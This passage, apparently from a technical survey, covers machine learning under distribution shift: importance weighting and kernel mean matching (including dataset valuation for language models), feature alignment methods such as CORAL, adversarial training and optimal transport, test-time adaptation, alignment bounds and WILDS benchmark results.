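Lu and colleagues say that unweighted training can fail under covariate shift when the model is not expressive enough. Their toy experiment shows that using a flexible model without weights may not be enough either when the target region has few examples, even though such a model contains a good approximation to almost any relation.

The 150 labelled source inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the 150 target inputs came from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. The outcome was a smooth wave plus noise with variance 0.01. The model was a sum of 50 Gaussian kernels centred on target inputs, which can follow such a curve closely, but on average only three or four source inputs lie above 2, where half of the target distribution is. The exact weights would have an effective sample size of about 10.

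| Training | Mean squared target error | Standard deviation over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.145 | 0.181 |
| Weights raised to a power | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Relative weights | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Weights and model together | 0.013 | 0.004 |

All four used the squared loss. The unweighted model had more than seven times the error of any weighted one, and its results varied far more between trials, so weighting reduced the variance in this case. The unweighted fit probably uses its flexibility on the left, where most of the examples are, and leaves the curve on the right loosely determined. With limited data, performance depends on how simple the fitted curve is in the target region, where even a flexible model can be too simple or too erratic.

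The last row is a method that Lu and colleagues call the one-step approach. Ordinary weighted training first estimates the density ratio w as well as possible and then trains with the estimate, so errors from the first step carry over into the second. The one-step approach chooses the weights g and the model f together, by minimizing an upper bound on the target risk. If the loss ℓ never exceeds m, then

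$$\tfrac12 R_{\text{target}}(f)^2\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[g\,\ell]\big)^2+m^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(g-w)^2\big]$$

The first term is the squared training loss under the weights g, and the second accounts for the error from using g instead of the true ratio. Both can be estimated with sample averages, up to a constant, as in uLSIF. The algorithm alternates between updating g with f fixed and updating f with g fixed, and a version for neural networks does both in small batches.

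For a fixed model, the best g is slightly lower than w wherever the model's expected loss is high. The fit then depends less on examples the model can't get right, but it also slightly underweights those parts of the target. The guarantee is weaker than for exact weights. Even with unlimited data and a weight model that contains the true ratio, it bounds the target risk only by √2 times the best achievable value of the training loss. The toy result is better than that bound suggests, and the error above the noise was half that of relative weights.

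### Kernel mean matching on benchmark data

The experiments that made KMM well known used real data with an artificial shift. Huang and colleagues took public datasets, kept training examples with a probability that depended on the inputs or the label, and tested on data without that selection. In 12 regression and 11 classification experiments, they compared KMM with unweighted training and with weighting by the inverse of the true selection probability, which a user wouldn't normally know.

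KMM had the lowest error outright in 13 of the 23 experiments and tied for the lowest in four more. The paper reports that KMM always improved on unweighted training, and the printed averages are consistent with this. In the selected results below, regression errors are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the labels, and classification errors are error rates.

| Experiment | Training examples kept | Unweighted | True selection weights | KMM |
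|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (regression) | 853 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Ailerons (regression) | 925 | 1.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| CPU activity (regression) | 1,462 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Digits 6 and 8, third selection scheme | 104 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Haberman, second selection scheme | 90 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 96 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| German credit | 214 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.280 |

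The largest gains came where the unweighted model was very poor. Always predicting the average label would give a regression error of 1, and in eight of the 12 regression experiments the unweighted model did no better than that. With KMM, the error was still above 1 in six of those eight. On the digits 6 and 8, the unweighted classifier was wrong more than half the time. These models were evidently far from the best the data allowed.

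Where the unweighted model was reasonable, the gains were mostly small. In 12 of the 23 experiments, the improvement was no larger than the margin printed beside the results. The German credit improvement of 0.003, for example, had a margin of 0.004. The paper also mentions that datasets with smaller samples showed no improvement, because weighting leaves too few effective examples, so "always" applies only to the listed experiments.

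Huang and colleagues describe their kernels as somewhat large and take this as a sign that KMM helps when the function to be learned is relatively smooth. A wide kernel produces a smooth, simple classifier, which is the misspecified case.

Three years later, the same group reached a narrower conclusion. Gretton and colleagues reported that the correction helps most, and most consistently, when the learning algorithm returns a classifier or regressor simpler than the data might suggest, as the theory of misspecified models predicts. This means that in the 2006 results the weights were partly making up for models that were too simple, a problem a user could also have addressed by choosing a better model.

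In a support vector machine, the penalty C partly controls how simple the classifier is. When C is small, many examples reach the limit βᵢC on their influence, so the weights affect the boundary. When C is large and the kernel is narrow enough to separate the two classes completely, no example reaches its limit, and changing the weights doesn't move the boundary unless a weight is zero or close to it. Tuning C and the kernel width for accuracy can remove much of the error that KMM would have corrected, so a fair test has to tune the unweighted classifier first.

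### Selection on the labels, and microarrays

Seven of the 23 experiments selected examples by label, which violates covariate shift, and KMM still had the lowest error outright in four of them. The same happened in a separate test on the breast cancer data, where Huang and colleagues kept benign cases with probability 0.1 and malignant ones with probability 0.9. They call the improvement remarkable because selecting by label contradicts the method's main assumption.

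Weights in x can correct most of the shift caused by selecting by label if the classes are easy to tell apart. Here, selection multiplies the odds of malignancy by 9. An input that is 99.9% likely to be benign in the target is still 99.1% likely to be benign in the source, so p(y|x) hardly changes. An ambiguous input that is 60% likely to be benign in the target is only 14% likely to be benign in the source. If nearly all inputs are as clear-cut as the first, selecting by label is almost the same as selecting by input.

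The microarray experiments used the same idea with far more input variables. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. One dataset held 102 samples from prostate cancer patients, 50 normal and 52 tumour, with 12,600 genes measured in each. Huang and colleagues put normal samples into the training set with probability 0.85 and tumour samples with probability 0.15, and tested on the rest. A typical training set had about 42 normal samples and 8 tumours, and the test set had about 7 normal samples and 44 tumours. Over 500 random draws, KMM was much more accurate than unweighted training, and its accuracy was very close to that of training with the true selection weights.

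With about 50 samples and 12,600 variables, KMM can't have estimated a density ratio in any detail. It more likely found two loose clusters and raised the weight of the one that was more common in the test set, which amounts to correcting the class frequencies. Even the correct weights, about 0.17 for a normal sample and 5.5 for a tumour, reduce the 50 samples to an effective size of about 11.

In a second test, the classifier was trained on one breast cancer study and tested on another, using the 2,166 genes measured in both. KMM again improved accuracy significantly. This test is more realistic because the shift was real, but measurement conditions also differed between the studies, which can change p(y|x). If p(y|x) changes, a good result for one pair of datasets is weak evidence about the next pair.

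### Networks that fit every label

Large neural networks are the extreme case of a large C. Lu and colleagues note that a model with enough parameters can fit any training labels, even random ones. Importance weights only control how training trades off the loss on some examples against the loss on others, and no trade-off is needed if the model can bring every example's loss close to zero.

In weighted kernel ridge regression, the weights β affect the coefficients only through the term λ diag(β)⁻¹. As the penalty λ goes to zero, this term disappears and the fitted curve passes through every training label, whatever the weights.

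With the log loss, the weights fade gradually during training. Take two examples, one of class −1 at x = 0 with weight 1 and one of class +1 at x = 1 with weight 10. The classifier is f(x) = ax + b, where a is its steepness, and it puts its boundary where f(x) = 0. For each steepness, the best boundary balances the two weighted losses. Once a is large, each loss is roughly an exponential function of the example's distance from the boundary, and the balance gives

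$$x_{\text{boundary}}\approx\frac12-\frac{\log 10}{2a}$$

| Steepness a | Best boundary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.49 |

At a steepness of 3, the heavier example pushes the boundary almost all the way to the lighter one. At 30, the boundary is close to the midpoint, where it would be with equal weights. Because the data are separable, a steeper classifier always has a lower loss, so training without a penalty keeps increasing the steepness. In the limit, the boundary maximizes the margin between the classes for any positive weights.

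The same calculation works in many dimensions. If an example lies on the right side of the boundary by a margin mᵢ, and the steepness is a, its weighted loss is approximately

$$\beta_i e^{-a m_i}=e^{-a\left(m_i-\frac{\log\beta_i}{a}\right)}$$

A weight therefore acts like a change of log βᵢ/a in the margin, and the change shrinks as a grows.

Training approaches this limit very slowly, however. With plain gradient descent, the steepness grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10 to 100 in this example would take around 10¹⁹ times as many steps. In a network whose training outputs correspond to a steepness of 30, the boundary is still offset from the midpoint by 4% of the gap, and larger weight ratios would move it further. Stopping early or penalizing large parameters keeps the steepness finite and preserves some of the effect of weighting. So does real overlap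 between the classes, if the network can't or doesn't memorize the ambiguous labels.

The derivation is exact for linear classifiers on fixed features. A deep network also learns its features, and the weights may influence them early in training, when the losses are still large. Even when the weights have little effect on a network, it may still need correction for the shift, because it can fit every source example and still be wrong between them, where the target inputs may be. Weighting the losses does little to change its predictions there. Weighted evaluation on held-out source data avoids this problem because held-out losses don't go to zero.

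### Valuing datasets for language models

A more recent method uses KMM weights before training, to decide which data to train on. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* considers a developer who wants to adapt a pretrained language model to a target task but has little data for it. The developer can buy other datasets, but only whole, and sees only a small preview of each before buying.

The method compares datasets by their gradients. The gradient gᵢ of dataset i is the direction in which its examples would push the model's parameters. If gᵢ points the same way as the target task's gradient g_tar, a small training step on dataset i also lowers the target loss. The inner product of gᵢ and g_tar is therefore a simple score for dataset i. This score doesn't account for redundancy, so two nearly identical datasets would both score highly even though the second adds little.

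KMM replaces the separate scores with a joint problem. It looks for weights w that make the combined gradient match the target's:

$$\min_{w}\;\tfrac12\,w^{\top}Kw-\lambda\,b^{\top}w\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i|w_i|\le k$$

K contains the inner products between the datasets' gradients, b contains their inner products with the target gradient, λ sets the scale of the match, and k is the number of datasets the developer can afford. This is KMM's quadratic program with gradients in place of feature vectors. The developer then buys the datasets with the largest positive weights.

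For example, suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and three datasets have the gradients (1, 0.1), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). Their simple scores are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a developer who can buy two datasets would choose the two identical ones. The weights (1, 0, 0.9) match the target exactly and select the first and third datasets. The paper attributes avoiding the duplicate to the limit on the sum of the weights, but the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) match the target equally well and have the same sum. These weights still lead to a sensible purchase, because the third dataset ranks first and one of the duplicates ranks second.

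Despite the shared algebra, this method is not a correction for covariate shift. Its weights don't estimate a density ratio, and they can be negative, which marks a dataset as harmful. The method also needs labelled examples of the target task to compute g_tar. But the size of K is no longer an obstacle, because the method weights tens or hundreds of datasets instead of tens of thousands of examples.

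In the main experiments, each language was a dataset. For Danish and Marathi, the developer could add up to 25 other languages to a 1.7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, and the score was accuracy on a multilingual multiple-choice test. For Thai, training used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in six languages. Every budget used the same number of training steps. The table gives the best accuracy over five budgets, for a single gradient and for a "task vector", the total change in the parameters after fine-tuning on a dataset.

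| Target | Gradient | Gradient with KMM | Task vector | Task vector with KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 46.11% | 46.21% | 46.15% | 46.24% |
| Marathi | 34.47% | 34.58% | 34.49% | 34.60% |
| Thai | 39.2% | 41.6% | 39.6% | 40.4% |

KMM improved the best result in all six comparisons, but the differences for Danish and Marathi are only about 0.1 points, and choosing languages at random reached 46.15% for Danish. On a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy would be about 0.5 points (less for the difference between two models that answer the same questions). The Thai gains are larger, but every Thai score is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests a test of 250 problems. The gain of 2.4 points would then be six problems. With task vectors, KMM was ahead at only two of the five Thai budgets.

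The gains were larger for instruction following, with seven auxiliary datasets covering mathematics, code and general tasks. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* computed the weights once on a model with 1 billion parameters and used the selected datasets to train larger ones. Compared with task vectors alone, KMM added 1.4 points for the small model and 0.4, 2.0 and 1.1 points for models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. If this holds up, a developer can save compute by valuing the datasets on a small model. For Danish and Marathi, the method was over 100 times faster than an approach that retrains the model on many random subsets, with similar accuracy.

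A more direct check compared the scores with training results. The paper trained a model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible sets of three languages out of eight, and ranked the sets by loss. Task vectors with KMM had a rank correlation of 0.40 with this ranking and found four of the ten best sets, when about two would be expected by chance. Without KMM the correlation was 0.18. For single gradients it was slightly negative, with or without KMM. The matching step therefore seems to help only when the underlying similarity measure is informative.

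The advantage over the simple gradient score disappeared both when the target task made up only a tenth of each training batch and when the preview of each auxiliary dataset grew to 64 examples. The paper attributes both results to the auxiliary data overwhelming the target's signal. That is plausible for the small target share, but the result for larger previews fits less well with the paper's theorem, in which the error in the weights falls as one over the square root of the preview size. The theorem also assumes that no dataset's gradient is a combination of the others, so it excludes exact duplicates, which are the clearest case for using KMM instead of scoring each dataset separately.

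## Aligning features instead of weighting examples

Importance weighting changes how much each source example counts but leaves the inputs alone, so it can't help when no source example resembles the target inputs. Feature alignment transforms the inputs until source and target look alike, then trains a classifier on the transformed source data and applies it to the target data.

Suppose a vibration sensor reads about 2 on a healthy machine and about 6 on a faulty one, and a replacement sensor adds 10 to every reading. Source and target readings no longer overlap, so weighting the source examples cannot make them match the target. Subtracting 10 from the target readings aligns them with the source, and the user can find this offset without labels by comparing the average readings from the two sensors.

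This repair relies on a different assumption from covariate shift. If the new sensor added 4 instead, a reading of 6 would mean a fault in the source and a healthy machine in the target, which is concept shift in the raw readings. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, assume that an unknown transformation T turns source inputs into target inputs and preserves the labels:

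$$p_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{target}}(y\mid T(x))$$

Lu and colleagues point out that unlabelled target data generally cannot determine a change in p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, unless the user assumes that some transformation makes the classes match.

Most alignment methods solve a version of one problem, which *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* gives as

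$$\min_{\varphi,\,f}\;\hat R_{\text{source}}(f\circ\varphi)+\alpha\,d\big(\hat p_{\text{source}}(\varphi(x)),\,\hat p_{\text{target}}(\varphi(x))\big)$$

Here φ transforms the inputs into features, f classifies the features, d is a distance between distributions, and α sets the weight of alignment relative to source error. The methods differ mainly in their choice of φ and d.

### Matching means and covariances

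Transfer component analysis (TCA), which dates from 2009, looks for a few new features on which the two samples have a small MMD. It pools the source and target inputs, computes their kernel matrix K, and solves

$$\min_{W}\;\operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}KLKW)+\mu\operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W^{\top}KHKW=I$$

Each column of W defines one new feature. The fixed matrix L makes the first term equal to the squared MMD between the projected samples, and the second term penalizes large coefficients. H subtracts the mean, so the constraint fixes the spread of every new feature. Without this constraint, the solution would be a constant feature, which is identical in both samples but contains no information.

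With a linear kernel, TCA favors directions in which the means of the training and deployment data agree. If a machine's vibration readings shift in service and its temperature readings don't, TCA will keep temperature and discard vibration, even if the vibration readings are the ones that reveal a fault.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) moves the source towards the target instead. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, center both samples at zero and look for a matrix A that gives the source inputs the target's covariance:

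$$\min_A\;\lVert A^{\top}C_SA-C_T\rVert_F^2,\qquad A=C_S^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2}$$

C_S and C_T are the source and target covariance matrices, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The formula for A holds when C_S is invertible. The formula's first factor removes the correlations in the source, and its second adds those of the target.

For example, take two sensor readings, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both source and target. Their correlation is 0.6 in the source and −0.6 in the target, a difference that standardizing each reading separately cannot remove. The matrices are

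$$C_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C_T=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.6\\-0.6&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.75\\-0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The source point (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5), and (1, −1) moves to (2, −2). Deviations shrink when the two features deviate in the same direction and grow when they deviate in opposite directions, which brings the correlation to −0.6.

Sun and colleagues add 1 to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices for stability. Their object recognition results hardly depended on this constant, but in the two-reading example, adding 1 would move the correlation from 0.6 only as far as 0.07.

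CORAL can also damage a classifier that needed no correction. Suppose a machine is faulty whenever its first reading is above zero, in both the source and target data. This is covariate shift, and a classifier trained on the original data makes no errors. CORAL moves the faulty source point (0.3, 0.9) to (−0.3, 0.9), where a target machine would be healthy. If the readings are normally distributed, a classifier trained on the transformed data misclassifies 20% of the target machines.

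Sun and colleagues tested both methods on object photos and product reviews. The table gives average target accuracy.

| Test | No adaptation | TCA | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects, hand-designed features, 12 shifts | 37.8% | 45.7% | 46.7% |
| Office objects, features from a fine-tuned network, 6 shifts | 65.5% | 56.8% | 69.4% |
| 40 object types in three photo collections, 6 shifts | 38.5% | 26.6% | 40.2% |
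| Product reviews, 4 shifts | 76.7% | 63.0% | 78.0% |

TCA did worse than no adaptation in three of the four tests. Some of that loss may come from the number of new features, which the user has to choose. CORAL was ahead on average in every test. Its largest gain, from 56% to 86%, was on a shift from SLR camera photos to webcam photos. On the product reviews, KMM reached 77.8% and beat CORAL on two of the four shifts, so that test does not show that alignment works better than weighting.

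### Training the features to match

A neural network learns its own features, so the distance between source and target can be part of its training loss. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, do this with the covariances of a layer's outputs. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the added loss for d features as

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

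For the two sensor readings above, this is (1.2² + 1.2²)/16 = 0.18. A network could reduce it to zero by producing the same features for every input, so the objective must also include the ordinary label loss. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that matching covariances may leave other differences between the distributions.

The MMD with a suitable kernel covers all such differences. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, added one adaptation layer and a loss for the difference between domains to an image network. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, matched several layers at once:

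$$\min_{\Theta}\;\frac1n\sum_i\ell\big(f_\Theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{l=6}^{8}\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\text{source features at layer } l,\;\text{target features at layer } l\big)$$

"Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks" starts from AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained on a large photo collection. AlexNet's early layers respond to general visual patterns and its last layers are specific to the original task, so the method freezes layers 1 to 3, fine-tunes 4 and 5, and applies the MMD penalty to 6, 7 and 8. Combining several kernels makes the penalty less dependent on a single kernel width. To avoid comparing every pair of examples, the method divides the data into groups of two source and two target examples, compares examples only within each group, and averages the results. Computation then grows in proportion to the sample size instead of its square, but the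 estimate is noisier.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, measure the difference with a second classifier, h, which tries to tell source features from target features. This is the same kind of classifier that can supply density ratios, but here the network learns features that make it fail:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,f}\;\max_{h}\;\;L_{\text{label}}(f\circ\varphi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(h\circ\varphi)$$

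Training updates the domain classifier h to lower its own loss, and updates the features φ to raise that loss while keeping the label loss low. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements this with a gradient reversal layer between φ and h. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, so a step that would have made source and target easier to separate makes them harder to separate.

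If the domain classifier has error rate ε on held-out features, a common measure of the remaining difference is 2(1 − 2ε). It is 2 for perfect separation, 1.6 for an error of 10% and 0 for guessing. A value near zero may mean only that the domain classifier is too weak to find the difference.

Sun and colleagues compared published results for these methods with their own on three shifts between sets of office photos:

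| Method | Product photos to webcam | SLR to webcam | Webcam to SLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the source only | 53.0% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| MMD at several layers | 66.0% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Gradient reversal | 67.3% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| CORAL on the fine-tuned features | 61.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

The trained methods improved most on the largest shift and scored slightly below the unadapted network when source and target were already similar. The scores come from different papers with different training procedures, so the small differences may not be due to alignment.

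### Moving examples by optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. With n source and m target inputs, it chooses how much mass γᵢⱼ to move from source input xᵢ to target input zⱼ:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\lVert x_i-z_j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac1n,\;\;\sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\frac1m$$

Courty and colleagues then move each source example to its place in the target, keep its label, and train on the moved examples.

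For the earlier source inputs 0, 1 and 2 and target inputs 1.5 and 2, the optimal transport plan sends the mass at 0 to 1.5, splits the mass at 1 equally between 1.5 and 2, and leaves the mass at 2 where it is. If each source input moves to the average of its destinations, the three end up at 1.5, 1.75 and 2.

On the same data, KMM gave the source inputs weights of 0, 0.75 and 2.25. It drops the example at 0 because nothing in the target resembles it, while optimal transport treats that example as a distorted version of an input at 1.5 and puts its label there. KMM is right if the machine runs under different conditions, and optimal transport is right if the sensor compressed the readings. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so the user has to know which one applies.

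The time needed to solve the problem exactly grows roughly with the cube of the sample size when both samples grow together. Courty and colleagues add an entropy term, which spreads the mass more evenly and makes the computation much faster. They also add a term that keeps source examples of the same class close together as they move.

### Adapting a trained network on target batches

The methods above need the source data during adaptation. Test-time adaptation needs only a trained network and unlabelled target inputs, so it suits users who received a model without its training data.

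The simplest version recomputes normalization statistics. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. After training, these layers normally use the means and standard deviations of the training data. Replacing those values with the statistics of the incoming target batch removes any shift or change of scale in each feature.

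In the sensor example, healthy readings have a mean of 2 and faulty ones a mean of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Half the source machines are faulty, so the source mean is 4, and the classifier raises an alarm when the normalized reading is above zero. The new sensor raises every reading by 10, so the unadapted classifier labels every machine faulty. If half the target machines are faulty, a large batch has a mean of 14, and recomputing the normalization statistics from that batch restores the original error of 2.3%.

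Small batches give noisy statistics. With four readings, the batch mean has a standard error of 1.1, more than a quarter of the distance between healthy and faulty machines. With 64 readings, the standard error is 0.28. A single reading always equals its own mean, so its normalized value is zero whether or not the machine is faulty. Image networks also average over positions within each image, so small batches harm them less.

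Unusual class frequencies can cause errors even in a large batch. Suppose the original sensor is still in place but only 10% of the machines in a batch are faulty. The batch mean is 2.4, so the alarm now sounds for any reading above 2.4, including those of about a third of the healthy machines. The error rises from 2.3% to 31%, although neither the sensor nor the machines changed. In a batch with no faulty machines, half would trigger the alarm. Blending the batch statistics with the source statistics reduces this error but leaves part of any real shift uncorrected. Pooling many batches helps only if the class frequencies even out over time.

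Entropy minimization goes further and trains the network on the target batch. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p₁, …, p_K is

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy of a network's prediction is high when the network is unsure and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1. The method takes gradient steps that lower the average entropy, often changing only the scale and offset that follow each normalization step. The hope is that the shift caused the uncertainty and that the network's more confident predictions are mostly right.

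For two classes, let p be the probability of a fault and a = log(p/(1 − p)) its log odds. The gradient is

$$\frac{dH}{da}=-a\,p\,(1-p)$$

A step that lowers the entropy therefore increases a if a is positive and decreases it if a is negative. Considered on its own, each prediction becomes more confident, whether or not it is correct. The effect is strongest at a probability of about 82% and disappears at 50%, so moderately confident predictions have the most influence.

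Predictions also affect one another through the shared parameters. Suppose nine healthy machines have log odds of −1.5, one faulty machine has log odds of +1, and the method can change only a common offset. The nine outweigh the one, so the offset falls. Once it has fallen by more than 1, the classifier labels all ten machines healthy, and further steps push the predicted probabilities closer to 0. Confidently predicting the same class for everything gives almost no entropy, so the loss alone doesn't prevent this. Batches dominated by one class are common because consecutive sensor records often come from one condition, and errors can accumulate if the network keeps its changes from one batch to the next.

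### When alignment is enough

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the bound behind many alignment methods in 2007. Consider a set of classifiers H. For any two of them, compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target, and let D be the largest such difference. Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and let λ* be that sum. Then every h in H satisfies

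$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{source}}(h)+D+\lambda^*$$

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D more than the rate at which they disagree in the source. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

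With a source error of 5%, a divergence D of 10% and a λ* of 4%, the target error is at most 19%. The user can estimate the source error and D from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but λ* depends on target labels. Alignment methods reduce the source error and D, and rely on λ* staying small.

### An aligned classifier that gets every target label wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that alignment can itself make λ* large. In their example, the input is a single number:

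| | Inputs | Label 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Uniform between −1 and 0 | x is above −0.5 |
| Target | Uniform between 1 and 2 | x is below 1.5 |

A classifier that predicts 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct everywhere, so λ* is zero. Adding 1 to source values and subtracting 1 from target values makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure.

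After this transformation, the source has label 1 above 0.5 and the target has label 1 below 0.5. At every point, any classifier is therefore right for exactly one of the two domains, so its source and target errors add up to 100%. The classifier with zero source error gets every target input wrong. The bound still holds, because λ* has risen from 0 to 1.

Replacing each target value x with 2 − x aligns the data just as well. The target again covers 0 to 1, but the label is now 1 for values above 0.5, as in the source, so the same classifier makes no errors on source or target data. Both transformations reach zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

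The original problem satisfied covariate shift because the same rule labels both ranges. The harmful transformation created concept shift by mapping inputs with different labels to the same point. Zhao and colleagues therefore give a second bound, which replaces λ* with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. That difference must be small after the transformation, and checking this again requires target labels.

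If φ is the same function for source and target and never merges different inputs, it can make the two distributions identical only if they already were. Under covariate shift they differ, so exact alignment with a shared φ always loses some information about the inputs. This is safe only when the lost information doesn't affect the label.

### Why changed class frequencies cause trouble

In the counterexample, half of the inputs have label 1 in both source and target, so alignment can fail even when the two domains have the same class frequencies. When the frequencies differ, exact alignment must cause errors.

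Suppose 50% of source machines and 10% of target machines are faulty. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses them raises alarms at the same rate in each. An alarm rate of 50% allows zero source error but gives a target error of at least 40%, and an alarm rate of 10% does the reverse. For any rate in between, the two errors add up to at least 40%.

Zhao and colleagues prove a result that also covers partial alignment. Let d_Y be the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure between 0 and 1, between the source and target class frequencies, and let d_Z be the same distance between the feature distributions. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

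$$\varepsilon_{\text{source}}+\varepsilon_{\text{target}}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

For the same machines with exact alignment, the bound gives only 7%, so it is loose, but it does show that reducing d_Z too far is harmful. It also holds when source and target have separate transformations, so giving each its own network doesn't avoid the problem.

The same arithmetic applies to optimal transport. Half of the source mass is faulty but only a tenth of the target mass is, so the transport plan must map at least 80% of the faulty source examples to healthy target machines while keeping their label as "faulty".

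Zhao and colleagues also trained an adversarial network on three collections of digits, two handwritten and one from photos of house numbers. The class frequencies differ between the collections. In all four source-target pairs shown, target accuracy rose rapidly over about ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, although the experiment does not rule out other effects of long training.

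One response is to weight the source classes before aligning. In the machine example, weighting each faulty example by 0.2 and each healthy one by 1.8 gives the source the same class frequencies as the target, so alignment no longer has to mix the classes. But the user has to estimate those frequencies without target labels, and even if the estimates are correct, alignment could still swap the classes, as in the counterexample.

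Another approach is to align inputs and labels together. *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) uses the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing target labels and chooses the transport plan and the classifier at the same time. This discourages moving a faulty example to a target input that the classifier labels healthy. But if the early predictions are wrong, the plan may reinforce them.

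*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Deep Neural-Network* (2023) describes a method that Stojanov and colleagues proposed for cases where p(x|y) changes. In their model, the label produces a hidden representation, which then produces the input through a process that differs between source and target. They use a separate encoding function for each domain to undo these processes and recover the representation. This helps when a sensor has been replaced, for example, but changed class frequencies still impose the same limit if the encoders make the overall feature distributions identical.

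### The WILDS comparison of 2021

Many early tests of feature alignment used shifts such as photographs to sketches. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gains carried over to shifts that occur in practice. WILDS is a collection of datasets in which source and target differ by, for example, hospital, camera, country or user. The extension added 14.5 million unlabelled examples across eight of the ten datasets.

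They compared ordinary training with CORAL, the domain-adversarial method, and several methods that use unlabelled data in other ways. Noisy Student trains a teacher network on the labelled data and a student on the teacher's predictions. SwAV first learns to group unlabelled images and then trains on the labels. They chose all settings by random search, scoring them on labelled data from a distribution separate from both source and target. They ran more than 600 experiments. The table shows target performance on five of the eight datasets.

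| Training | Tumours, new hospital | Land use, later years | Animals, new cameras | Wealth, new countries | Reviews, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 0.49 | 54.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 0.36 | 53.3 |
| Domain-adversarial | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 0.33 | 53.3 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 0.42 | – |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 0.45 | – |
| Ordinary, with labels for the extra data | – | 58.7 | 44.0 | – | 56.4 |

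The columns show accuracy for tumours, accuracy in the worst region for land use, an F1 score for animals, a correlation for wealth, and accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile for reviews. Higher is better in all of them.

CORAL and the adversarial method had lower average scores than ordinary training on all six datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tested them, including a dataset of molecules, though some gaps were within the variation between runs. An implementation error probably doesn't explain the adversarial method's low scores, because the same code beat ordinary training on a standard photo-to-sketch test. CORAL did not beat ordinary training on that test, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

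Changed class frequencies may explain part of the result. Species mix differs between cameras and wealth differs between countries, so forcing the features to match could remove real differences. The comparison did not test this explanation.

Training on a network's own predictions, a close relative of entropy minimization, also had mixed results. Pseudo-Label, which updates those predictions with every batch, reached only 67.7% on tumours, while Noisy Student, which updates them rarely, reached 86.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the predictions continuously may hurt performance.

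Knowing how the conditions differ often helped more than alignment. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and training on randomly altered images, including altered colors, raised accuracy at detecting tumors from 70.8% to 82.0% without any target data. Labels helped even more. In land-use classification, the best method that didn't use labels for the extra data closed only about an eighth of the gap between ordinary training and training with those labels.

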